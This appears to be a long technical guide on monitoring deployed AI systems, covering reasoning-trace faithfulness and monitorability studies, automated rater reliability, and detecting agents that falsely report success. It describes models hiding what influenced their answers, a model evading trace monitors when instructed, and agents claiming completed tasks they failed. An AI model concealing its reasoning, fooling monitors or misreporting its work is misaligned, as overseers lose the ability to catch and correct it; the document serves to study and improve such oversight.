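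Training a process reward model usually requires step labels, which are slow and expensive to get from human annotators. A cheaper method, similar to the one Huang and colleagues used for ProbGuard, has a model continue from each step many times and records how often it reaches the correct answer. This can give a good label to a flawed step if the model usually repairs the flaw later. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to review such labels, prompting it to mark a step as incorrect if later reasoning corrected a flaw in it, even when the final answer is right. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids step labels and trains on a language model's estimates of where the first error occurs.

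Researchers often test these models on ProcessBench, a set of solutions to mathematics problems, each labeled with the position of its first error or as having none. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* defines the benchmark's F1 score as the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on correct solutions. A model that locates 60% of the first errors and accepts 90% of the correct solutions scores 72 out of 100, while one that always answers "no error" scores 0. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) also uses PRMBench, which takes an ordinary average of two F1 scores, so results on the two benchmarks are not comparable.

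*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares several process reward models on ProcessBench. Its method, RSP, did 9.2% better than a supervised model trained in the same experimental setup. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on large amounts of additional step-level data, had the best overall result. A model trained on pseudo-labels, which software generates in place of real step labels, had a very low F1. Locating errors therefore still seems to depend on good step labels. An operator who wants to score traces about dental records or tax forms would probably have to pay experts to label the steps.

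### Coherent but wrong, untidy but right

Suppose the veterinary clinic asks the office assistant how much of the painkiller to give a dog that weighs 44 pounds. The guideline gives a dose of 0.1 mg per kilogram, so the correct answer is 2 mg. Here are two possible traces:

| Step | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The dog weighs 44 pounds | The dog weighs 44 pounds |
| 2 | 44 / 2.2 = 20 kg | 44 × 2.2 = 96.8 kg |
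| 3 | The dose is 1.0 mg per kg | The dog weighs 20 kg |
| 4 | 20 × 1.0 = 20 mg | 20 × 0.1 = 2 mg |
| Answer | 20 mg | 2 mg |

Trace A is coherent, but its answer is ten times the correct dose. In trace B, the model multiplies when it should divide, then switches to the correct weight without withdrawing its first result. Under Galileo's rules, trace A should get 1 and trace B should get 0. Trace B would also get 1 if the model had written "that is too heavy, I should have divided".

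A perfect process reward model would flag trace A from step 3 and trace B from step 2. It would catch the overdose but also flag the correct answer, because its definition still counts an error that is later corrected. A model trained on sampled continuations might accept trace B, since many continuations would correct the weight.

An evidence rater with access to the guideline would reject the dose in trace A and accept the one in trace B. For this question, the operator would learn more from the evidence rating than from either kind of coherence rating.

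### Faithfulness and undisclosed hints

Even a trace with true premises and valid steps shows how the model reached its answer only if the trace is faithful. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which it can fail to be:

- The model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification for it.
- The model needs to write the trace to compute the answer, but the words do not describe that computation.
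- The wording carries information that an ordinary reader cannot see.

Each failure requires a different test. Testers can add a cue to the question and check whether the trace acknowledges it. They can also alter the trace, or reword it without changing its apparent meaning, and check whether the answer gets worse. A coherence rater would probably miss all three failures because the text can still read well.

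In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a professor favoured one of the options. They then examined the cases where a model changed its answer to the hinted one. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A trace that didn't disclose the hint could argue for the hinted option on its merits and still be coherent.

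Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that such failures occur because the models don't need a trace to choose the hinted option, so the trace may be only a justification written afterwards. If a task is too hard to do without a trace, they argued, the model has to reason in the text, where a monitor can read it. This matters for safety because complicated misbehaviour, such as carrying out a long plan, may also require a trace.

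### Failures when the trace is necessary

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* and found that it does not always hold. They point out that a model may need the trace to reach an answer without needing it for the influence the monitor is looking for. For example, a model might need a trace to convert a patient's laboratory values into familiar units, but then use the patient's age without mentioning it.

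To measure such influences, the researchers ran the same medical case many times with and without one attribute, such as the patient's sex. They then compared how often the model gave the correct diagnosis:

minimum influenced share = (correct rate with attribute − correct rate without) / correct rate with attribute

Suppose the model is correct in 50% of the runs with the patient's sex and 40% of the runs without it. The minimum influenced share is (0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 20%, which means that the patient's sex must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. The monitorability score compares this with the share of correct traces that use the attribute in their reasoning:

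monitorability score = share of traces that use the attribute / minimum influenced share

The score is capped at 1. If 5% of the correct traces use the patient's sex, the score is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25. A language model labeled whether each trace used the attribute or merely repeated it from the question. Of 498 of these labels, 93% to 95% matched the researchers' own.

Bürger and colleagues counted a trace as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer when they made it answer immediately. This required hard tasks with many options, so the model had to choose among 10 thyroid conditions, 48 diseases or 14 Olympic sports, based on facts about a patient or athlete. They sampled at least 1,000 traces per case and condition to estimate the rates, and left out attributes that raised the correct rate by 8 percentage points or less.

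On the thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct responses, and a field called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never used either attribute, so both had monitorability scores close to zero. The scores for sex and age were also well below 1 on the task with 48 diseases. Two other attributes had scores below 1, but not by a statistically significant amount.

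A further experiment tested whether the model added these influences only at the end. The researchers took traces written without the attribute, stopped each one at the point where the model had settled on an answer, and inserted the attribute into the question. This produced only about 7% of the total effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. The attributes therefore seem to have most of their effect on the reasoning while the model is writing the trace, even though the text doesn't show it.

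The tested models had at most 31 billion parameters, and the tasks were harmless, so the results may not carry over to larger models or to dangerous behaviour. The score also doesn't penalize false claims of influence, so a model that listed every attribute as important in every trace would get a perfect score. An operator can't use the method to rate a single response, because it only shows how often an attribute had an influence across many runs.

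Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work better when the behaviour in question requires many consecutive steps of computation. They think Emmons and colleagues probably tested such tasks, which would explain the nearly perfect monitorability in those experiments. On this view, a monitor has a good chance of finding a long plan in a trace but may miss a slight bias that affects many small judgements.

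### Five conditions for monitoring traces

Davies and Bearman place faithfulness in a chain of five conditions. If one fails, the later ones offer little protection. They propose that developers report one indicator for each:

| Condition | What developers should report |
|---|---|
| The trace exists and the model needs it for complex reasoning | Access to raw traces and details of the model's architecture for qualified outsiders |
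| People can read the trace | Average legibility on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| The trace is faithful | Results of several tests that together cover the three failures |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | Share of harmful behaviours that the monitor misses |
| The trace adds something to monitoring actions alone | Difference in performance with and without the trace |

Coherence is not among the five indicators. A coherence rating depends on the first two conditions, because the rater needs a trace it can read, but a high rating doesn't show that the other three are met.

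Davies and Bearman selected the indicators from 21 candidates, which they scored for qualities such as informativeness and feasibility. About ten researchers commented on the highest-scoring ones. The scores depend partly on judgement, and nobody outside the project scored the candidates.

The November 2026 version of the framework includes an audit of what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose. All three fully report how much the trace improves monitoring, but only partly report the other four indicators. They also use different tests and definitions, so outsiders can't easily compare their results. For example, Google DeepMind reports legibility in the recommended form but publishes its work on faithfulness mainly in separate research papers. Most of the figures come from the developers' own private tests. Davies and Bearman recommend repeating the audit with evaluators who have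 access to the raw traces.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra and other models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of Astra's traces compared with earlier models. For the same tasks, OpenAI showed a monitor only the trace, only the actions and outputs, or everything. The monitor then answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The tests come from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), and the score depends on both how many real cases the monitor finds and how many harmless ones it clears.

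With only the trace, the monitor did worse on Astra than on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths, mainly because Astra writes shorter traces, which often omit evidence the monitor needs, and more of its traces are empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length, but it remained in two sets of tests, one on destructive actions and the other on health questions that included a patient's opinion. In these tests, something the testers had added changed Astra's answers, but the trace gave a reason that looked independent of it. A coherence rater would probably approve of such a trace.

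The monitor did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol when it could see only the actions and outputs. In some tests this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. But the monitor did worse on Astra at most lengths when it could see everything.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also examined Astra. Without writing a trace, Astra had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes on mathematics problems, meaning that it solved half of the problems that take a person that long. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 3.6 minutes. UK AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. Astra's traces also had a more compressed style and more unclear phrases, although the testers could generally understand them.

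Astra is also better at following instructions about how to write its trace. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed them 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. This makes traces less trustworthy, and when OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released the model because in other tests it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions. However, if future models decline in the same way, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

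OpenAI is still investigating what gave Astra greater control over its traces, but is "quite confident" that changes in architecture were not the cause. Fortune (2026) reported on Astra's use of looped transformers, a design that lets a model do more computation before it writes each word. Several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because other developers might take the design further, not because it necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

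Davies and Bearman report milder concerns at the other two developers. Google DeepMind describes monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", but considers its traces legible and informative. Gemini 4 Argon has no more control over its traces than Gemini 3.1 Pro has over traces of similar length. Anthropic found slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Claude Mythos Preview. The company's tests consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. Since each developer uses its own tests, these findings don't show whose traces are easiest to monitor.

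### When the deployer sees only a summary

Many companies that build services on another developer's model never see the raw trace. Developers may withhold it because competitors could use it to train their own models and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. These companies may instead receive a summary written by a separate component. In 2025, OpenAI tested the component that summarizes traces for its o3 and o4-mini models and scored it 0.95 for avoiding unsafe content.

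A summary that leaves out unsafe content is safer to show to users but less useful for a monitor, because the missing content may be what the monitor should find. Summaries can also make traces look more coherent. A summary of trace B might read, "The model converted the dog's weight to 20 kg and multiplied it by the dose." This omits the contradictory weight of 96.8 kg, so the rater would give the summary a rating of 1. The deployer also can't test faithfulness by altering or rewording the trace, because this requires the raw text.

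Some responses may have no summary. In UK AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of summaries were missing for long simulated cybersecurity tasks. UK AISI warned that this could undermine monitoring if it also happens in ordinary use.

Under Galileo's rule for missing summaries, such gaps can make a dashboard look better. Suppose 5% of the office assistant's summaries are incoherent, and the rater catches all of them but passes every response that has no summary. If 30% of the summaries are missing, the dashboard shows 3.5% of responses as incoherent. If 80% are missing, the figure falls to 1%, even though the reasoning has not improved. Charting the missing share next to the coherence rating would reveal the cause.

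### What incomplete traces can still reveal

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls the monitoring of traces a "new and fragile opportunity". Its contributors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Traces can reveal intentions that a model's actions alone may not, such as whether it did badly on a test on purpose.

The tests of Astra show the decline, but they also support this case. Monitors that could read the trace still did much better overall than monitors that saw only actions. OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems that it could solve only by writing out its reasoning, and told it to work on them secretly during a programming task. A monitor that saw everything detected this work every time. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI said that its trace monitoring would probably have caught the agents that broke into the AI company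 Hugging Face in July 2026, but the monitoring was not running then.

A monitor can be useful even if most unsafe responses have uninformative traces. Suppose only 30 of the office assistant's 100 daily unsafe responses have a trace that openly describes the harmful step, and the monitor flags all 30. It also wrongly flags one in 10,000 safe responses, or about 100 a day. Its precision is then 30 / 130, or 23%, compared with 0.9% for the monitor in the earlier example. But the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that a response is safe, because the share of unsafe responses falls only from 0.010% among all responses to 0.007% among unflagged ones.

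## How reliable automated raters are

A rater is reliable if it gives the same response the same score every time, and valid if its score tracks the fault that the operator wants to find. Suppose an operator runs a rater ten times on the dental response and gets a risk score of 0.10 each time. The rater is perfectly reliable here, but the score is wrong because the agent destroyed records that the practice had to keep.

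*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven language models kept their verdicts after harmless edits and changed them after edits that mattered. The models rated whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some edits changed only a claim's wording or format, so the correct verdict stayed the same. Others changed the claim itself, for example from a method that works in one basin to a method that works in all basins, and human annotators confirmed that such edits mattered. At thresholds where the raters kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, they changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered, so a test of stability alone would have greatly overrated them.

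### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of responses that get the same verdict on every run. This share falls as the number of runs rises. If a rater calls a response unsafe 90% of the time, two runs match 82% of the time and three runs all match 73% of the time. Figures based on different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

Testing validity requires reference labels. Suppose a human expert and a rater each flag 20 of 1,000 responses, and 10 of these are the same:

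| | Expert flags | Expert does not flag | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Rater flags** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Rater does not flag** | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The automated rater and the expert agree on 980 of 1,000 responses (98%), but the rater flagged only half of the responses that the expert flagged, a recall of 50%. A rater that never flagged anything would also agree with the expert 98% of the time, so percent agreement has the same weakness as plain accuracy.

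Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance if they kept their flag rates but chose the responses at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The probability that both would flag a response by chance is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and the probability that neither would is 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604. These add up to a chance agreement of 0.9608, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49. For the rater that never flags anything, kappa is 0.

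Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is also 0.49 in this example. Unlike basic kappa, it works with any number of raters, with missing scores and with ordered scales, where scores of 1 and 5 can count as a larger disagreement than scores of 4 and 5. *Rating Roulette* (2025) treats an alpha of 0.8 as the desired level.

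Both measures depend on how common the fault is. In a test for *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts and an automated rater judged 100 dialogues between a client and an AI counsellor. The rater found 91.5% to 95.2% of the harmful dialogues, depending on whose labels were the reference. Overall agreement was 78% to 87%, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. These figures imply that most of the dialogues were harmful, which makes chance agreement high, and that the rater did worse on the harmless ones. Testers should therefore report recall and the false-alarm rate alongside kappa.

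An overall figure can also hide a failure in one category. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compared a rater's labels with one person's on 105 responses. The rater matched 35 of the 38 responses that the person labelled as compliance and 18 of the 21 refusals, but only 5 of the 27 labelled "safe help". On a much larger set, three versions of the rater's prompt agreed unanimously on 75.1% of responses, which doesn't reveal this weakness. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for most types of label, one rater's agreement with the reference labels was at or near what it would have achieved by always giving the most common answer, even though its prompt included the behaviour expected in each case.

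Some reliability coefficients from psychological testing reflect the test set more than the rater. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example of a set of responses on which even a rater that made no errors would get a coefficient of 0.52, which is low enough to suggest an unreliable rater.

### Variation between runs

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so their verdicts can change from run to run. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models repeatedly compare pairs of responses on 29 tasks. Their verdicts flipped 13% to 14% of the time on average, but one model's flipped 56% of the time on one reasoning task. In *Rating Roulette*, alpha over three runs on a set of general questions ranged from 0.27 for Llama 3.1 to 0.56 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

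*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found safety raters to be much more consistent. Six raters scored 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals three times each, and each rater gave differing verdicts on only 0.5% to 4.8% of the replies. However, harmful replies and refusals are easier to tell apart than two similar answers, and the researchers turned off random sampling. All eight raters in the study agreed on just 55.5% of the replies. One of the eight only searched for keywords, which lowers this figure, but at least some of the raters must have been consistently wrong.

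An automated rater's average scores vary less between runs than its individual verdicts. For *MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for German public administration, GPT-4o mini scored 200 items per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide. A dashboard can therefore show a steady daily average even if many individual flags would change on a second run.

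An operator can also average a rater's scores from several runs on the same response. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each. The intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of consistency, is roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from differences between the solutions that persist across runs. It was 0.75 for a single run and 0.94 for the average of five. Averaging five runs takes five times as much computation as a single run, and it doesn't correct a mistake that the rater makes every time.

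### Rubric wording, style and length

Renumbering the levels of a rubric can change an automated rater's scores, even if the descriptions stay the same. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering, so that the description of the highest level had the lowest number, then converted the new scores back to the original scale and compared them with the old ones. Across 35 combinations of rater and test set, no rater was completely unaffected, after allowing for ordinary variation between runs.

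That allowance is hard to get right. *JudgeSense* (2026), which provides 880 items, each with two wordings of the instructions, warns against simply subtracting a rater's usual inconsistency from its sensitivity to wording. If a rater is already inconsistent, changing the wording can reduce its agreement only a little further, so the subtraction can make it look insensitive to wording.

A rater's verdict sometimes doesn't depend on the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test with 1,000 medical conversations in which researchers reversed the meaning of the criterion but left the conversation and the response unchanged. The rater should then have reversed its verdict, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases for responses from one model and 32.2% for responses from another. A language model wrote the reversed criteria, so faulty reversals may explain some of these failures. An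 operator can run the same test on a few dozen responses before relying on a new rubric.

*Know Thy Judge* (2025) and Zhou and colleagues (2026) both found that the style of a response can change some safety raters' verdicts. However, most raters in the 2026 study hardly reacted to style, and a stricter grading prompt removed most of the effect in one model.

Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that language-model raters favoured longer answers, but Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of 21 raters and about 541,000 judgements in which this preference was negligible. Length can still distort the tests used to evaluate raters. In RewardBench, a public test set whose developers tried to control for length, the shorter response is correct in 59.7% of pairs. Chen and colleagues found that a simple model using only surface features could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets.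 A rater can therefore score above chance on such a set without judging the quality it is supposed to measure.

### Leniency towards a model's own work

Some operators ask an agent to check its own work, which saves them from setting up a separate rater. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) tested this with ten models. In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote code to fix software problems and rated whether the code was correct, while the researchers ran tests to see whether it worked. When GPT-5 received the code in a new conversation, as if a user had submitted it, its ratings had an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the rating was a follow-up question in the original conversation, and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the code in a single response. The ratings rose mainly for incorrect code, where operators most need low ratings.

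Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, so the effect seems to come from where the code appears in the conversation. An operator can mostly avoid the effect by copying each action into a new conversation for rating. A test on stored examples would probably miss the effect. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code, the AUROC was 0.99 in every arrangement. Khullar and colleagues used simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is unknown.

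A rater can still favour its own answers in a new conversation. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that each of its medical raters ranked its own answers higher than the other raters did. This was true even of Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

A model may also deserve the high ratings it gives itself, so a fair test has to control for quality. With such controls, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, two weaker Claude models showed almost no preference, and Llama 3 8B favored other models' answers. The child-safety test *CAREBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family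 preference in any of three model families. The bias is common but not universal, and an operator can check for it by having a rater from another family score a sample of the same responses.

### Errors that raters share

Using several raters helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. For *k* raters whose errors have an average correlation of *c*, a standard formula gives the number of independent raters that would provide as much information:

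effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. Each model decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and was scored against the majority label of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective raters. A majority vote of all nine was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent raters of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. People disagree on many of the items, but the difficulty of the items explained only a small part of the gap.

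Stronger models still tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better of two responses. On a general test set, each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as independent raters would have been. On 300 pairs about safety, their average accuracy was 71%, their majority vote was right on only 68%, and the three were equivalent to 1.37 independent raters. A panel of 11 that combined frontier models with weaker open ones was equivalent to 3.11 independent raters, but its majority vote was right on only 71.3% of the safety pairs.

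*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. In newer tests by Hossain and colleagues, errors correlated about as strongly between models from different developers (0.42) as among Google's models (0.40). Buying raters from three companies may therefore add less independent checking than an operator hopes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models share many errors even with commercial decision models, which work differently.

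Operators can also make raters agree more without making them more accurate, so agreement among raters is a poor substitute for human labels. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five raters apply a rubric, then had one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite the clauses they disagreed on most. On news summaries, agreement among the raters (alpha) rose by 0.069, but their agreement with experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations, neither improved.

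### Safety raters compared with people

In several tests, safety raters agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people labelled 90 responses for undesirable behaviour, two people per response. Kappa was 0.76 between people and 0.71 between people and the rater. *Chain of Risk* (2026) used a balanced sample of 80 to check ratings of reasoning traces as well as answers. For the label "unsafe", kappa between raters and people was 0.71 on traces and 0.74 on answers. On traces, a rater and a person chose exactly the same severity level 84.7% of the time, compared with 80.9% for two people.

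*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes a stricter test, which compares GPT-4o's ratings with clinicians'. Across 1,350 pairs of ratings, GPT-4o underestimated a high potential for harm in 4.5% and overestimated it in 3.9%. These are percentages of all pairs, including those in which neither GPT-4o nor the clinician rated the potential for harm as high. GPT-4o gave that rating in 21.8% of the pairs. If clinicians did so about as often, GPT-4o missed about a fifth of the cases they considered most dangerous.

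How people do the labelling affects how reliable a rater appears. *DailySafe* (2026) audited 300 conversations and found that Claude Opus 5.5 had given the right safety verdict in 89.7%. The audit included inspecting disagreements one by one, and a reviewer who knows the rater's verdict may be swayed by it. *PsychoSafe* (2026) used two annotators who worked independently and did not see the raters' scores. Kappa between people and the raters was 0.56 to 0.61, and a rater scored the psychological quality of the responses 0.56 points higher than one annotator did and 0.94 points higher than the other. The two tests differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of blinding.

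### Agents that wrongly report success

An agent may tell a customer that a refund is on its way when it never issued one. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success and compares two ways of detecting it. The main data are 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by models from eight families. After each run, software compared the final state of the database with the state the task required, and 1,730 runs had failed. Advani sorted these failures by searching the agents' closing messages for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I cannot", which gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. A person checked 200 of the clear cases and agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

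False success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Telecom was the only area with such a check, so other differences between the tasks may explain the low figure.

Five language models, prompted in five different ways, judged from transcripts whether an agent had completed its task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an AUROC of 0.64 when it did not see the agent's closing message. Giving the raters the full task specification did not help. They tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of success even when the agent had failed. All five models are now old, so current ones may do better.

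Advani also trained a simple text classifier on false and true successes from the same collection of runs. It counts words and pairs of words, gives rarer ones more weight, and combines them in 300 small decision trees. The classifier never checks the database. It takes about a millisecond per run, whereas a language model takes about four seconds. The table shows how the classifier and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when they flagged different shares of runs:

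| Runs flagged | Classifier: recall | Classifier: precision | Claude: recall | Claude: precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

With 10% of runs flagged, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and Claude found 13%, but half of the classifier's flags were false alarms.

The recall figures are not directly comparable because, judging from the table, false successes made up about 7% of runs in the classifier's test but about 45% in Claude's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect rater that flags 10% of runs can find only about 22% of them. But this difference explains little of the gap in recall. If Claude kept the same recall and false-alarm rates on a set with 7% false successes, it would find about 15% of them by flagging 10% of runs, and only about one flag in ten would be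 correct.

The classifier's 72% is probably too high an estimate for new tasks. Its results in the table fit an AUROC of about 0.91. Advani reports 0.94 when the same tasks could appear in training and testing, and 0.83 when the test tasks were all new, so the table probably reflects the easier test. The classifier's input also includes the closing messages that determined the labels. This overlap does not seem to explain its success, because hiding the 30 most important trigger words lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, and the AUROC was still 0.92 with the closing messages removed.

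The classifier transferred well to agents built on models not in its training data, with an average AUROC of 0.91. It transferred poorly between airline and retail tasks, at 0.67, or 0.70 for a simpler version without decision trees. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new area, the simpler version improved to 0.83, while the version with trees got worse. In another set of runs, where agents used personal apps, a classifier trained on the sequence of the agents' commands reached 0.95 on new tasks, but it only had to separate false successes from honest failures, not from real successes.

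An operator with labelled failures from its own service could use such a classifier to decide which runs to check first. When the classifier flagged 10% of all runs, it flagged about 5% of the sound ones, which for the office assistant would mean some 50,000 false flags a day. When the result of an action is visible in a database, querying the database is more reliable than either kind of rater.

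### When the reference labels are weak

Measured recall and kappa are only as reliable as the labels used to compute them. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists with the same instructions rated 360 AI responses about mental health. The ICC between them ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on which quality they were rating, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Some were consistently stricter than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Averaging their ratings would hide this difference without showing which standard is right.

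Labelling errors also lower the scores of good raters. Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses are faulty, and a human labeller catches 18 of them but wrongly flags 10 sound ones. A perfect rater, which flags exactly the 20 faulty responses, would have a recall of 18 / 28, or 64%, and a kappa of 0.74 against these labels. A kappa of 0.61 can therefore be a good result if two people reach only 0.56, as in the safety test *MUSE* (2026).

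Experts can also agree on a wrong answer. Two reviewers who saw only the dental practice's folder would probably both accept the seven-year period, and a rater that did the same would agree with them. This risk grows when agents do work that reviewers cannot do or have no time to check. Testers should use checkable outcomes where these exist, as Khullar and colleagues did by running the code. Otherwise, testers can give reviewers the sources and time they need, let them answer "cannot judge", and report how often reviewers give that answer.

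### Validating a rater

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends checking a rater's consistency before comparing it with people. The operator can run the rater several times on the same responses, then do the same with a reworded prompt. If the verdicts change often, the operator should fix the inconsistency before paying for human labels.

For the comparison, two qualified people should label each response without seeing the automated rater's score or each other's label. The tester calculates kappa between their two sets of labels before they discuss any disagreements, because this shows how much agreement the rater could reasonably reach. A third expert can then settle the remaining disagreements.

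A random sample is inefficient when faults are rare. For the office assistant, 1,000 random responses would probably include no unsafe ones. The monitor from the first example flags 10,089 responses a day, of which 90 are unsafe, so a sample of 1,000 flagged responses should contain about nine. The tester should therefore oversample high-scoring responses, but also label some with low scores.

Such a sample needs weights, as *MUSE* points out for its own validation. Suppose the tester finds nine unsafe responses among 1,000 flagged ones and one among 1,000 unflagged ones. The unweighted recall is 9 / 10, or 90%. But each flagged response in the sample represents about 10 responses in the traffic, and each unflagged one represents about 990. The weighted recall is about 91 / (91 + 990), or 8%. This estimate depends almost entirely on the one unsafe response found among the unflagged ones,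 so it is too uncertain to use by itself.

Planted cases give another estimate of recall. The tester writes or collects responses with known faults and sends them through the same software as live traffic, without carrying out any of the actions. If the rater flags 45 of 50 planted cases, its recall on cases like these is probably between 79% and 96%. Matched pairs are especially useful. For example, the agent deletes the records in one dental response and asks first in the other, and the rater should flag only the deletion. The set should include recent output from the monitored model, because older examples can fail to reveal the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found. The tester should also check whether a simple classifier can identify the planted cases by their length or format. If it can, high recall on them may not carry over to real faults.

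The operator should repeat these tests whenever the rater's model, prompt, rubric or threshold changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) describes such an audit of different model sizes and successive releases, though it covers only two model families. Changes in the surrounding software matter too. Before their experiment, Han and Kim tested each rater on 30 invented items, half clearly good and half clearly bad, and replaced one model whose output failed a format check. They later traced the failures to the provider's batch service, which had not enforced the required format.

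The old and new versions of a rater should score the same labelled responses, and the tester should compare their scores case by case. If the old version catches 45 of 50 planted cases and the new one catches 43, the new version may have missed the same five cases plus two more, or it may have missed seven that the old one caught and caught the five that the old one missed. In the second situation, the new version detects a noticeably different set of faults, so the operator should read those 12 cases before switching.

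## Thresholds, alerts and human review

In the first example, 90 of the monitor's 10,089 daily flags are correct, a precision of 0.9%. An operator can raise precision by reducing false alarms or by having a second rater check the flags.

### Fewer false alarms

A rater with the same 90% recall but a false-alarm rate of 0.1% instead of 1% would wrongly flag about 1,000 safe responses a day, so its precision would be 90 / 1,090, or 8.3%. For half of all flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009%, or one safe response in about 11,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, a tester would need about 33,000 safe responses without a single false alarm.

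Raising the threshold on the existing rater costs less, but it also lowers recall. If a higher threshold reduces the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and recall to 60%, 60 of the 1,060 responses flagged each day are unsafe, a precision of 5.7%. The rater then misses 40 unsafe responses a day instead of 10.

### A second rater

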